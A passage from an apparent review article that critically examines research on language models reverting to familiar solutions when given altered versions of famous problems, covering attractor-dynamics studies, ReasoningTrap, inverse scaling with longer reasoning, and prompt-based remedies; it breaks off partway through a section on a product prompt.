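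The study also estimated how much of each change in a system's state came from outside input and how much from the system's own previous state. In five language models working out multi-step answers, more of the change came from input, while in recordings from rat and monkey brains, more came from the previous state. None of the models showed a rise in self-sustaining activity across tokens after settling on an answer. These results give little support to the idea that a model gets drawn into a stored solution. But the classification depends on how many dimensions the researchers use to describe the input, and they weren't studying memorised solutions.

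Some newer networks do loop by design. The models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) refine an internal answer until it stops changing. That final answer is literally an attractor, and it is supposed to be the correct one. One of the models, with only 27 million weights, solved 91.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles.

An attractor can also be a wrong answer. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) took a puzzle that a looped network had failed and ran the network on it 100 times with random noise added to its internal state. In 92 runs, the state stayed in the same wrong region. In the other eight, it escaped and the network solved the puzzle. This is good evidence that the wrong answer acted as an attractor, at least for that puzzle. Ordinary chatbots don't apply the same layers repeatedly until an answer settles, so we can't assume the result applies to them.

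### Attractors in name only

Researchers sometimes call an answer an attractor just because it is common. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) asked small models how many times a token was repeated. One Llama model with 3 billion weights kept answering 14 once there were more than ten repetitions. The paper calls 14 an attractor, but "default answer" would describe the finding just as well. Nobody disturbed the model to see whether it would return to 14, and its answer rose above 40 when there were 35 to 40 repetitions.

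Awadhiya's *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics* assumes that correct chains of reasoning lie in deep, wide basins and false ones in narrow, unstable ones. The method samples several chains and gives more weight to those with lower "energy", a quantity calculated from the model's uncertainty. It raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on grade-school mathematics problems from 84.7% to 90.1%. This improvement doesn't establish that the basins exist, because combining several answers often helps whether or not they do. A return test would check whether a chain of reasoning recovers after being disturbed partway through.

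Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, treat a model's layers as steps in time. They gave Llama 3.1 8B seven questions about each of four fictional worlds, including *Harry Potter* and *Star Wars*. The model's internal states had separated into four clusters by layer 24, although the questions had few words in common. The researchers estimated each cluster's attractor by averaging its states. In a related test, they used such averages to recognise and block questions about particular fictional authors, and caught more than 90% of those questions with little loss in the model's other answers.

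To support the dynamical interpretation, they fitted a simple rule to the model's states. Applied repeatedly, the rule moves a state from the model's input to the cluster. They required the rule to be *contractive*, meaning that it always brings any two states closer together. Repeating a contractive rule leads to the same fixed point from any starting point, so the fitted system was certain to have an attractor whether or not the model has one. A rule fitted to the *Harry Potter* cluster would also move a question about *Star Wars* there. The researchers avoided this by fitting a separate rule to each concept, but then something else must determine which rule applies to a question.

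Clustering by subject is also weak evidence of reversion. The altered surgeon riddle and the original would presumably both fall in a cluster for riddles or for surgeons, but a model could keep them close together and still preserve the difference that decides the answer.

### Spoiling and repairing an answer

A more direct method is to interfere with the model while it writes. Akarlar (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*. He sampled 20 continuations for each of 61 prompts, such as one beginning "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe". For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false continuations, so he could compare correct and false runs that started from the same input.

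He then used *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run into another. He patched one layer at a time, just after the first new token, running three trials on each of eight of the prompts. At the most effective layers, values from a false run spoiled 87.5% of correct runs, while values from a correct run corrected 33.3% of false ones. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that false answers lie in a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

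The asymmetry may have a simpler cause. Without patching, the model answered correctly in only 10.4% of new runs, so correct runs were unusual, and many kinds of interference might have returned the model to its usual behaviour. Akarlar compares the spoiling rates with this 10.4%, but that figure is the rate of correct answers. A better baseline would be the share of correct runs that turn false when values are copied in from an unrelated prompt. He reports controls only for the repair of false runs.

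He also concludes that lasting repair requires several steps, because the success rate at layer 20 rose from 12.5% when he patched one step to 33.3% when he patched four. But in another of his experiments, patching only that same step at layer 20 succeeded in 29.2% of trials. Each figure comes from 24 trials, so chance could explain most of the apparent benefit of patching more steps.

The false answers weren't stored solutions. Many of the prompts asked about invented things, such as a "Krasnov Effect" in quantum mechanics. Akarlar also concludes that correct runs are fragile and false ones stable, which is the reverse of what Awadhiya assumes, so the two papers use "attractor" for different kinds of answers.

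### Codes stored in a model's weights

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) make the most detailed case for the attractor account in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*. Nobody can be sure how well a model knows real facts, so they invented 1,600 entities with names such as E000836 and assigned each a random five-digit code.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to recall the codes. Training left the original weights unchanged and stored the codes in a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. In some runs the adapter changed only the attention heads, in others only the feed-forward layers, and in others both. In one form of training, every request for a code had the same wording. Another form used 53 different wordings, some with an irrelevant sentence in front.

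The researchers put a code in the prompt that conflicted with the one the model had learned. After training with a single wording, the model never gave the learned code. With the adapter in the feed-forward layers, it gave the prompt's code in 59% of cases and neither code in the rest.

After training with 53 wordings, a model with the same kind of adapter recalled every code it had learned, however the researchers phrased the question, but it could no longer read a code from the prompt. When the prompt's code conflicted with the stored one, the model got the first digit of the stored code right about 77% of the time, but its accuracy fell to near chance by the fifth digit.

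Liang and colleagues interpret the stored codes as basins and the prompt as a temporary force that steers the model away from them. In their account, varied training makes the basins strong enough to resist the prompt. Some of their results don't fit this interpretation well. If a stored code were an attractor over generated tokens, a run that began with its first digit should have become more likely to continue with the rest, but it became less likely to.

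The model also failed on all 50 questions in which the prompt supplied the code of an entity it had never learned. It had no stored code for those entities that could compete with the one in the prompt. Since none of the training examples required the model to read a code from the prompt, it may simply have stopped doing so.

### Nearness to a memory

The researchers also measured how close the model's internal state was to each memory. For every learned entity, they averaged the final-layer states produced by several wordings of the question and called the average the centre of a basin. The distance from a new state to the nearest centre averaged 22 for codes the model had learned, 102 for conflicts and 133 for entities it had never seen. This distance separated learned codes from invented ones perfectly, and the model's confidence separated them less well.

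This distance may therefore be a useful warning sign for invented answers, but it doesn't establish attraction, because a state can be close to an average without having moved toward it. In a Hopfield network with well-separated memories, a slightly damaged pattern moves to the nearest memory. But when Qwen invented a code that belonged to another entity, it was the nearest entity's code only about 16% of the time. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to a bias in how the model converts its final state into digits.

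They also followed the model's internal state through all 36 layers during conflicts. After varied training, the state was closer to that of a run that recalled the stored code than to that of a run that followed the prompt, at every layer and every digit. But they produced the prompt-following run with the adapter turned off, so part of the difference may reflect the adapter's general effect on the network. The model was also getting digits wrong even while its state seemed close to the memory.

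The study's nearest equivalent to flipping a unit is a test with random noise. The researchers added noise to the numbers that represent the input tokens and checked whether the model still produced the right code:

| Noise per number, as a share of the input's length | Errors, 53 wordings | Errors, one wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | about 4% |
| 1% | about 6% | about 91% |

These disturbances are larger than they look because they affect each of the 2,048 numbers in a token's representation. Noise equal to 0.5% of the representation's length on each number adds up to about 23% of that length (0.005 × √2,048 ≈ 0.23). At 2% per number, the model trained with varied wordings failed almost every time.

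The stored codes tolerate some disturbance, and varied training makes them more tolerant. But the test recorded only the output, so it can't show that the internal state returned to the stored code. A disturbance could last through every layer and still leave the same digit with the highest score. Random noise is also a poor model of a user's edit, which replaces a word's representation with that of another meaningful word.

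### Experiments that do measure return

Text-diffusion models offer a much closer parallel to the Hopfield network. They start with random tokens and repeatedly revise the whole passage, instead of adding one token after another. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) replaced some tokens in a passage with random ones and counted how many of the original tokens the model restored.

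Models trained on little text restored their training passages perfectly. When given new passages, they changed even the uncorrupted tokens. With more training text, recovery of the training passages got worse and recovery of new passages got better, until the two rates were the same. The basins around the training passages had shrunk, and new passages had become stable too. Larger models needed more text to reach that point.

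This is a true return test on stored text, and the models trained on little data behave as the analogy predicts. But the result counts against a general attractor account of chatbots, whose training sets are very large. In a model trained on enough text, a sensible new passage can be as stable as a memorised one, so an altered riddle might also remain unchanged. Famous riddles could be an exception because they occur so often. Testing that would require varying how often one passage appears, whereas Pham and colleagues varied the total amount of text.

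Other experiments test whether an ordinary language model's internal state returns to its usual path after being disturbed partway through the layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) shifted the state at different layers and found that, after shifts at middle layers, it moved back toward its usual path fairly reliably. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a fixed vector to the state and found that the effect along that vector's direction shrank exponentially over the following layers.

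The state did return, but to the path it would have taken *for the same prompt*. The experiments did not show it moving toward the solution of another, more famous problem. When the prompt is a near variant of a famous problem, this kind of correction would help preserve the user's change, because the undisturbed path already includes it.

The network also responds more to some changes than to others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the internal state at an early layer of six models and measured the effect near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect rose sharply once the rotation was large enough. They compared directions that correspond to a concept, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two such directions.

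They describe the point at which the effect breaks through with the formula

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1.

Here a and b are the amounts of change along the two directions, each measured against the amount that would break through on its own. If p is 2, only the total size of the change matters. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger than a change along a single concept to break through. For concept directions, p averaged about 2.3, so an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be about 5% larger. For random directions, p was about 2.

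The difference is modest, but it fits the analogy poorly. Replacing a mother with a father is a change in meaning, and the models absorbed changes along a single meaningful direction less readily than mixtures. In a Hopfield network, a flipped unit is no harder to absorb than other kinds of damage.

### No direct test on near variants

None of these experiments disturbs a model while it solves a near variant of a famous problem. The studies that use near variants record what the model writes. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, for example, found borrowed solutions to altered logic puzzles but didn't measure internal states. In one response reported by Zhao and colleagues, a model reasoned its way out of the correct answer, −1. This looks like a return to a stored solution, but it is a single case, and the old answer was in the prompt.

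An older experiment could serve as a model for the missing test. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) blended the internal states of two prompts after the first layer. The output hardly changed while the blend stayed within one region, then changed abruptly when the blend crossed into another. Untrained networks had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Prompts that differed in meaning generally fell into different regions.

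Researchers could blend a famous riddle with its near variant in the same way. If the two fell into one region, the model would treat the variant almost exactly like the original. The controls would be riddles of similar difficulty that aren't famous, with edits of the same size. The attractor account predicts that the states of the famous riddle and its variant move closer together over the layers than those of the control pairs. If they stay as far apart as the control pairs and the model still gives the familiar answer, its states still reflect the change, but something else has more influence on the answer.

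### A default that one clue can change

A model can strongly prefer one answer without anything holding it to that answer. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) tested this with puzzles that have several correct solutions. In one kind, the model assigns five items to five places, and a list of exclusions leaves exactly two, four or six valid arrangements. Six open models answered each puzzle 32 times.

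All six models had a clear default. On puzzles with six solutions, a model's most common solution made up 28 to 47 percentage points more of its valid answers than it would if the answers were evenly spread. The models also tended to have the same default. Taken alone, these answers suggest that the default is an attractor.

The researchers then added facts that ruled out every solution but one. For puzzles with six solutions, the three main models had given the rarest solution 4 to 10% of the time. With the added facts, they gave it 95 to 100% of the time. A single fact was enough for 197 of the 288 solutions tested. The models didn't fall back on the default, even though the puzzle was otherwise the same.

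Facts that leave only one solution also make a puzzle easier, so Hou and Tang tried changes that added no information. When they reversed the order in which the prompt listed the possible places, the share of answers matching the default predicted for the new order rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. In another experiment, they left an earlier answer in the conversation. One model repeated that answer more often when the puzzle allowed several solutions, but it still found the other solutions just as well when a clue required them.

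Much of the default behaviour resembled an ordered search that stops at the first solution it finds. A search that starts with the item with the fewest possible places predicted the answers best. On new puzzles where it disagreed with a search in name order, it matched 42 to 48% of the main models' answers, while the name-order search matched 11 to 16%. Hou and Tang treat this as a description of the answers and make no claim about the computation inside the models.

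These puzzles had no famous solution to memorise, so the study can't rule out attractors for the surgeon riddle. The models also worked through the puzzles in writing, and most produced far fewer valid answers without that step. The study does show that a model can give the same answer repeatedly and still respond to a small, relevant change, so the fact that an answer is common isn't evidence that it is an attractor.

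### Attractor states in long conversations

People also use "attractor state" to describe what happens when two copies of a chatbot talk at length without a task. The conversation often drifts to a characteristic subject or style, and with some models it ends in word-for-word repetition. Here each step is a whole message, and the state is the conversation so far.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, studied a simpler version of this question by feeding GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps. He inserted text partway through and grouped the final outputs by similarity. About 40 tokens of well-chosen text were enough for half the runs to end in a different group from an undisturbed run with the same start. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different groups about 35% of the time by chance, so the inserted text had a much smaller effect than the 50%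 figure suggests.

Many of the disturbed runs later returned to their original group. When the model's context held only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens caused a lasting departure in about 36% of runs. When the context held the whole history, 400 tokens did so in just over half of runs, and 1,500 tokens in 75 to 80%. Some runs therefore seem to have returned because the inserted text had dropped out of the context, rather than because an earlier state pulled them back.

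Unlike this drift, reversion can happen in the first sentence of a single reply, right after the model has read the altered problem. Reversion also produces the answer to a particular known problem, whereas a drifting conversation can settle into a subject or tone that matches no stored text. A model that often drifts in long conversations may therefore be no more likely than another to give the old answer to an altered riddle.

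## Whether longer reasoning corrects the answer or drifts back to it

A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences before it answers, which could help or hurt when a familiar problem has been slightly changed. While writing out its steps, the model can take the changed detail into account and discard a hasty first answer. But it can also return to the familiar method at any step, because each step builds on the text before it, so a paragraph about the famous problem makes another one more likely.

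Both expectations have some support. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that a prompt that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 spell out the situation and the task before answering raised its success rate on the car wash question from 0% to 85%. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models from seven families and found that reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for the others.

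But a model can also change a right answer to a wrong one, as in the REVERSEMATH response that calculated −1 and then went back to 20 after more reasoning. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The First Impression Problem* that reasoning models form a guess as soon as they read a question, and that this guess is a key trigger of redundant reasoning when it conflicts with later steps. On a near variant, the first guess would often be the canonical solution.

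### The ReasoningTrap problems

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that long reasoning often makes reversion to familiar solutions worse. Their test, ReasoningTrap, consists of 80 puzzles and 84 mathematics problems.

One puzzle alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which a breeding pair multiplies and the monthly totals form the Fibonacci sequence. In the variant, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without long reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and solved the original problem instead.

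Another prompt includes the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", which refers to a famous puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The model treated the "not" as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Such an error is possible, but it is odd to assume one in a sentence whose only purpose is to rule out the usual problem.

GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each of 220 mathematics competition problems. OpenAI's o4-mini then checked whether each version was free of contradictions and had a solution different from the original's. A person with mathematical training reviewed the versions that passed, and only 84 of the 1,100 were kept. The 80 puzzles cover only ten types, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

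### Two measures of drift

To measure how far a model's reasoning drifts toward the old solution, Jang and colleagues split it into paragraphs. A program called an embedding model turned each paragraph into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. The researchers then compared each paragraph with two written solutions, one to the original problem and one to the variant:

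contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original's solution / all paragraphs.

A wrong answer could also mean that the model had misunderstood the new condition. They therefore calculated a second score, p-pass@1, which leaves out runs that showed no sign of understanding it:

p-pass@1 = correct runs that understood the condition / all runs that understood it.

GPT-4o-mini judged from the first 15 paragraphs of each run whether the model had understood the condition. Suppose a model answers one variant 16 times and the grader finds that it understood the condition in 12 runs. The score is the share of those 12 runs that are correct, so six correct answers give 50%. If one of the other four runs is also correct, ordinary accuracy is 7/16, or about 44%. If nine of the 20 paragraphs in a run are closer to the original problem's solution than to the variant's, that run has a contamination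 ratio of 45%.

The p-pass@1 score hardly changed while the ratio stayed below about 40%, but fell steeply above that. In reasoning models' failed runs, the ratio tended to rise as the reasoning went on, which is consistent with drift toward a stored solution. Models without long reasoning showed no consistent rise.

The ratio is a rough measure. It counts every paragraph toward one solution or the other, even one that contains only "let me check that again", and it may count a paragraph as contaminated when it mentions the old method only to reject it. When the correct solution is two sentences long and the original problem's solution is a long derivation, almost any calculation will look more like the derivation. The 40% threshold also doesn't show what causes failure, because a model that has already adopted the wrong method will write more paragraphs about it.

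The reasoning a model writes may also differ from the computation that produced its answer. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this point in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), though she agrees that reasoning improves results.

Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models got around a stated condition:

- *Interpretation overload*: the model considers so many readings of the question that it abandons the plain one, and sometimes switches between readings partway through.
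- *Input distrust*: the model assumes a typing error, a bad translation or some other mistake in the question.
- *Partial instruction attention*: the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more conspicuous ones.

The Tower of Hanoi case is an example of input distrust. Long reasoning may give a model more opportunity to assume that the prompt contains a mistake.

### Models with and without long reasoning

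The table gives the puzzle results for seven pairs of models. The two middle columns cover only runs in which the model understood the condition, and the last two cover all runs.

| Model without long reasoning → with it | Without, understood | With, understood | Without, all runs | With, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, same model | 74.3% | 38.3% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, same model | 74.2% | 38.5% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
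| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same model | 80.0% | 65.9% | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same model | 70.1% | 69.4% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 66.2% | 51.7% | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o → o4-mini | 63.6% | 56.4% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 40.9% | 39.1% | 30.2% | 38.4% |

The reasoning versions have the lower p-pass@1 score in every row, by 36 points for both Qwen3 models but by less than one point for Gemini. The mathematics variants gave similar results, with a large gap for Qwen3-235B and almost none for Claude.

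The first four rows compare one model with reasoning switched on and off. The other pairs differ in more than reasoning, so those comparisons can mislead. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), reasoning seemed to harm a conversational trait when separately trained models were compared, but the harm disappeared when reasoning was switched on and off within 11 models. The Qwen3 result doesn't have this problem. However, Qwen3 also did much worse on the flawed multiple-choice questions in *Inverse IFEval* when it used reasoning, so the way Alibaba trained this family may explain part of the gap.

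The p-pass@1 score probably favours models without long reasoning. The grader checked whether the text contained steps similar to the correct solution, which is not quite the same as checking whether the model understood the condition. It saw only the first 15 paragraphs, which may hold all of a short answer but only the beginning of a long one. When the whole answer fits, passing the check comes close to being right. In the last row of the table, QwQ-32B is slightly behind on this score but eight points ahead when all runs count.

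Some of the answer keys are also wrong. The paper prints six of the mathematics variants as examples, and three have faulty answers:

- One asks for all real x, other than 1, for which (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key accepts x = 3 and x = −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction built from the digits 1 to 9. The solution arrives at 1/36, although 1/84 is possible.
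- A third asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number above 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

A model can lose a point for carefully rejecting x = −1, even though a careless answer would get it. Finding three faulty keys out of six makes small differences on the mathematics problems hard to trust, though it doesn't show that half of all 84 are wrong. The large Qwen3 gap on the puzzles is more convincing because their answers are simpler.

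### Cutting the reasoning short

Another of Jang and colleagues' experiments tests the effect of length more directly. They interrupted Qwen3-32B after a set number of reasoning tokens and made it answer at once. The table shows its accuracy over all runs on the variants of AIME problems and on the originals:

| Limit on reasoning | Variants | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |
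| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |

The model did best on the variants with the shortest reasoning limit, whereas its accuracy on the originals was highest with the longest. It evidently found the right answer to many variants within 2,000 tokens but would have abandoned it if allowed to continue. With reasoning switched off, it got 43.4% of the variants right, so a little reasoning may have helped before more did harm, although the margins of error are about seven points. The paper doesn't report how often the model replaced a correct answer with the original problem's answer, so some of the later errors may be unrelated to the original problem.

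A model's reasoning can also get stuck when no famous problem is involved. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found what it calls thinking traps in 89% of failures on a curated set of mathematics problems not altered to resemble better-known ones.

OpenAI's o4-mini showed a different trend from Qwen3. On the variants of MATH-500 problems, its p-pass@1 score rose from 39.1% at low reasoning effort to 51.8% at medium and 53.5% at high. The main comparison used the low-effort scores, which put o4-mini below GPT-4o's 46.3%, but it would have beaten GPT-4o at medium or high effort. The effort setting is a poor measure of reasoning length, though, since *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that it changed the length only modestly.

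### Trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One set has 812 trivial counting questions worded like well-known paradoxes. The birthday paradox is that among only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. The altered question mentions a room of *n* people and a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, then asks for the number of rooms, which is one.

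Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse on these questions when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Their reasoning typically began with a remark that the problem resembled a particular paradox and continued with methods suited to that paradox.

Adding irrelevant mathematical puzzles to the prompt would normally make a question harder, but here it tended to raise accuracy, most of all for OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues explain that the puzzles made the paradox less recognisable, so the model focused more on the actual question. This fits reversion well, although the study counted all wrong answers, not only those that matched the paradox's usual answer.

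In a related task, the prompt says "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant mathematics, and asks for the number of fruits. Claude Opus 4 got almost every answer right without reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. In the reasoning the researchers read, models first got distracted, then considered the simple answer, and finally returned to the distraction. So a model can drift away from a correct answer even when no stored solution is involved.

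The effect didn't appear on standard arithmetic tests, where accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. The researchers also ranked five answers to each question by length and often found that the longest were the least accurate, but a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

### What tests on newer models show

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of ReasoningTrap on models from 2026. Other tests suggest that strong reasoning models no longer have a general disadvantage, but few of those tests measure how often a model reverts to the familiar solution.

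*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the clearest gain from longer reasoning. It tested GPT-5.4 on problems about what is in front of or behind what. Raising the reasoning effort from none to low increased accuracy by 20.6 points and made the model more consistent across equivalent versions of a problem. On the longest problems, however, even with high effort, it got 94% right in the original wording but only 65% in the equivalent one. Because the two versions are equivalent, the test can't show whether the model fell back on a familiar answer.

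Reasoning models also clearly beat ordinary ones on the problems about Alice's siblings from Nezhurina and colleagues, and on the medical questions in mARC-QA, which are closer to slightly changed versions of familiar questions.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on other models' written reasoning. Backtracking, or returning to an earlier step to try something else, helped them with arithmetic under changed rules, but by default they did too little of it. On factual questions they backtracked too much, which lowered their accuracy. Their choice of strategy depended more on irrelevant features of the wording than on the structure of the problem. For such models, the amount of reasoning matters less than whether they recognise which problems need it, and a slightly changed version of a familiar problem looks like one that doesn't.

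Reasoning can lower accuracy on simple tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual letters, when the prompt included one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 81.9% with reasoning and 89.9% without it. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same either way.

Models still revert to familiar solutions. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) changed one condition in each of several scientific problems so that the usual method no longer applied. The researchers calculated in advance what the usual method would give, and several models returned exactly those numbers. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations did so, including the strongest ones. Several numbers are very unlikely to match by accident, so this is better evidence of reversion than a low score. The study doesn't show whether the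 models would have done better or worse with less reasoning.

The large disadvantage that Jang and colleagues measured in Qwen3 therefore seems limited to some models from early 2025, since even then it was almost absent in Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is uncertain whether the disadvantage has since disappeared. Testing this would require giving near variants to the same 2026 models with reasoning on and off.

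### Reasoning learned from letter puzzles

Chain-of-thought means writing out intermediate steps. If a model has only learned to imitate the steps in its training data, writing more of them won't help when a problem needs a different sequence. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

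The task uses short strings of letters and two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. Applying F1 and then F2 to APPL gives NCCY and then CCYN. The model has to write both the intermediate string and the final one. On combinations it had seen in training, it was right every time. The table shows what happened with new combinations:

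| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate step right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1–F1, F1–F2, F2–F1 | F2–F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2, F2–F1, F2–F2 | F1–F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2 | F2–F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2–F1 | F1–F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the model had been trained on both operations but failed to combine them in a new way. Zhao and colleagues explain that it finished the problem like the most similar combination from training. For F1 applied twice to APPL, the correct sequence is NCCY and then APPL again, but a model that finishes as if the second operation were F2 writes CCYN. This is a small-scale example of reversion, because the model takes a correct first step and then finishes in a familiar way.

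In the last two rows, the model carried out the operations in the order it had learned, but the final string was still correct because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. A model can therefore reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. It can also get the early steps right and still give a wrong answer.

The researchers also varied length and format. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Adding a meaningless token to the prompt also caused errors. The failures were easy to repair, since a model quickly learned a new kind of combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data in further training.

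The paper supports its argument with a theorem that limits a model's average error on new data:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data.

Here B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how much the test data differ from the training data, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When the test contains only combinations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so the theorem does not establish whether the model will fail. The argument therefore depends on the experiments.

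The blogger Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, doubts that the experiments reveal much about real reasoning models. He objects that a model with about 600,000 weights is far too small. He also argues that the task of applying fixed operations is only computation, because the model has no alternatives to weigh and no chance to say "wait" and change course. He adds that people often fail outside their own field, and that the paper doesn't compare its models with people.

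The current version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. It includes models with up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, and reports similar trends when Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B are trained further on the letter task. But training a large model on a few letter combinations still mainly shows what it learns from a narrow set of examples. With only three combinations to learn, a model can treat each as a separate task without doing worse, which isn't true of a model trained on ordinary text.

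Goedecke's point about changing course is also hard to answer with these experiments, because the models learned by copying correct solutions. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which lets a model try different approaches. Several studies have tested whether this teaches models to combine skills in new ways, with mixed results:

- *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used string operations much like those in the letter task, and found that reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations.
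- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had models combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could solve problems with more numbers and build expressions whose structure they hadn't seen in training.
- In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where models wrote programs to simulate moving objects, success on unseen combinations rose from near zero to 60–70%.
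- *Select and Improve* (2026) found an improvement only when the earlier training had included some combined problems.
- In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both.

The near-total failure in the letter task therefore doesn't reflect a general limit on models that reason in steps. A narrower limit appears in both *RL Grokking Recipe* and *OMEGA*, where success stayed near zero on most problems that needed a kind of solution the models had never practised. This could explain failures on mathematics variants where the edit makes the usual method fail. It can't explain failures on the infertile rabbits puzzle, which needs no new method.

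## What reduces the failure, and how often the strongest models still show it

The most direct remedy for problems like the infertile rabbits puzzle is to state the changed condition too plainly to miss. A clause that did this clearly improved two models' accuracy on CORE-100. In coding, adding one clause reduced over-editing, and adding one sentence stopped agents from following outdated instruction files.

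These remedies work only if the user knows in advance what the model will get wrong. Someone who already knows that the car has to be at the car wash doesn't need to ask whether to walk there. A more general instruction would be more useful, such as Anthropic's instruction to quote every premise of a classic puzzle, but that wasn't enough when Willison tried it.

### Stating the goal before the answer

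In the first of two studies on the car wash question, Jo tested an instruction that doesn't mention cars at all. It uses a scheme called STAR, which job applicants follow to structure their answers in interviews. The model has to write down the situation, the task, the action that achieves the task, and the result, in that order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of six conditions, with the car wash 100 metres away:

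| Added to the question | Answers that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role, and facts about the user and her car | 6 of 20 |
| The role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| The role, STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts included that the user was at home and that her car was in the driveway. That is all a person would need, but only six answers were right. STAR added no facts and produced 17 right answers, a difference far too large to be chance. Jo also credits the facts with 10 percentage points on top of STAR and the further background with another 5, but those gains are two answers and one answer, so they could easily be luck.

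Jo attributes the improvement to the line about the task. In all 17 correct answers, that line was mainly about the car, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and in the three failures it was about the person. Once the model has written a line about moving the car, it is more likely to answer "drive". But a model that writes such a line has already recognised what the errand requires, so the line may be a sign of success rather than its cause.

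Jo didn't test a prompt that simply asked the model to think step by step, which would have been a useful comparison. Longer answers alone can't explain the result, because with only the adviser role, the model took almost as long to reply as with STAR (a median of 7.6 seconds against 7.9) and was wrong every time.

In about 70% of the failures, the model treated the question as one about distance. In about 10%, the reply stated that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking. One reply read, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive."

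After each failure, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Without any added prompt, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 failed runs. With STAR alone it did so in two of three, and with STAR and the facts it failed once and did not correct itself. Jo suggests that a model is harder to correct once it has written a full argument for walking, but the four failures with STAR are too few to show this. The follow-up question also points to the mistake, so it doesn't test whether the model could find it by itself.

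### The same instruction inside a real product

The improvement largely disappeared when Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the same four steps inside the prompt of a working product. The product, InterviewMate, coaches people during job interviews. Its prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, whereas the prompt in the first study had about ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same question 20 times with the short prompt and 20 times with each of two user profiles in the long one:

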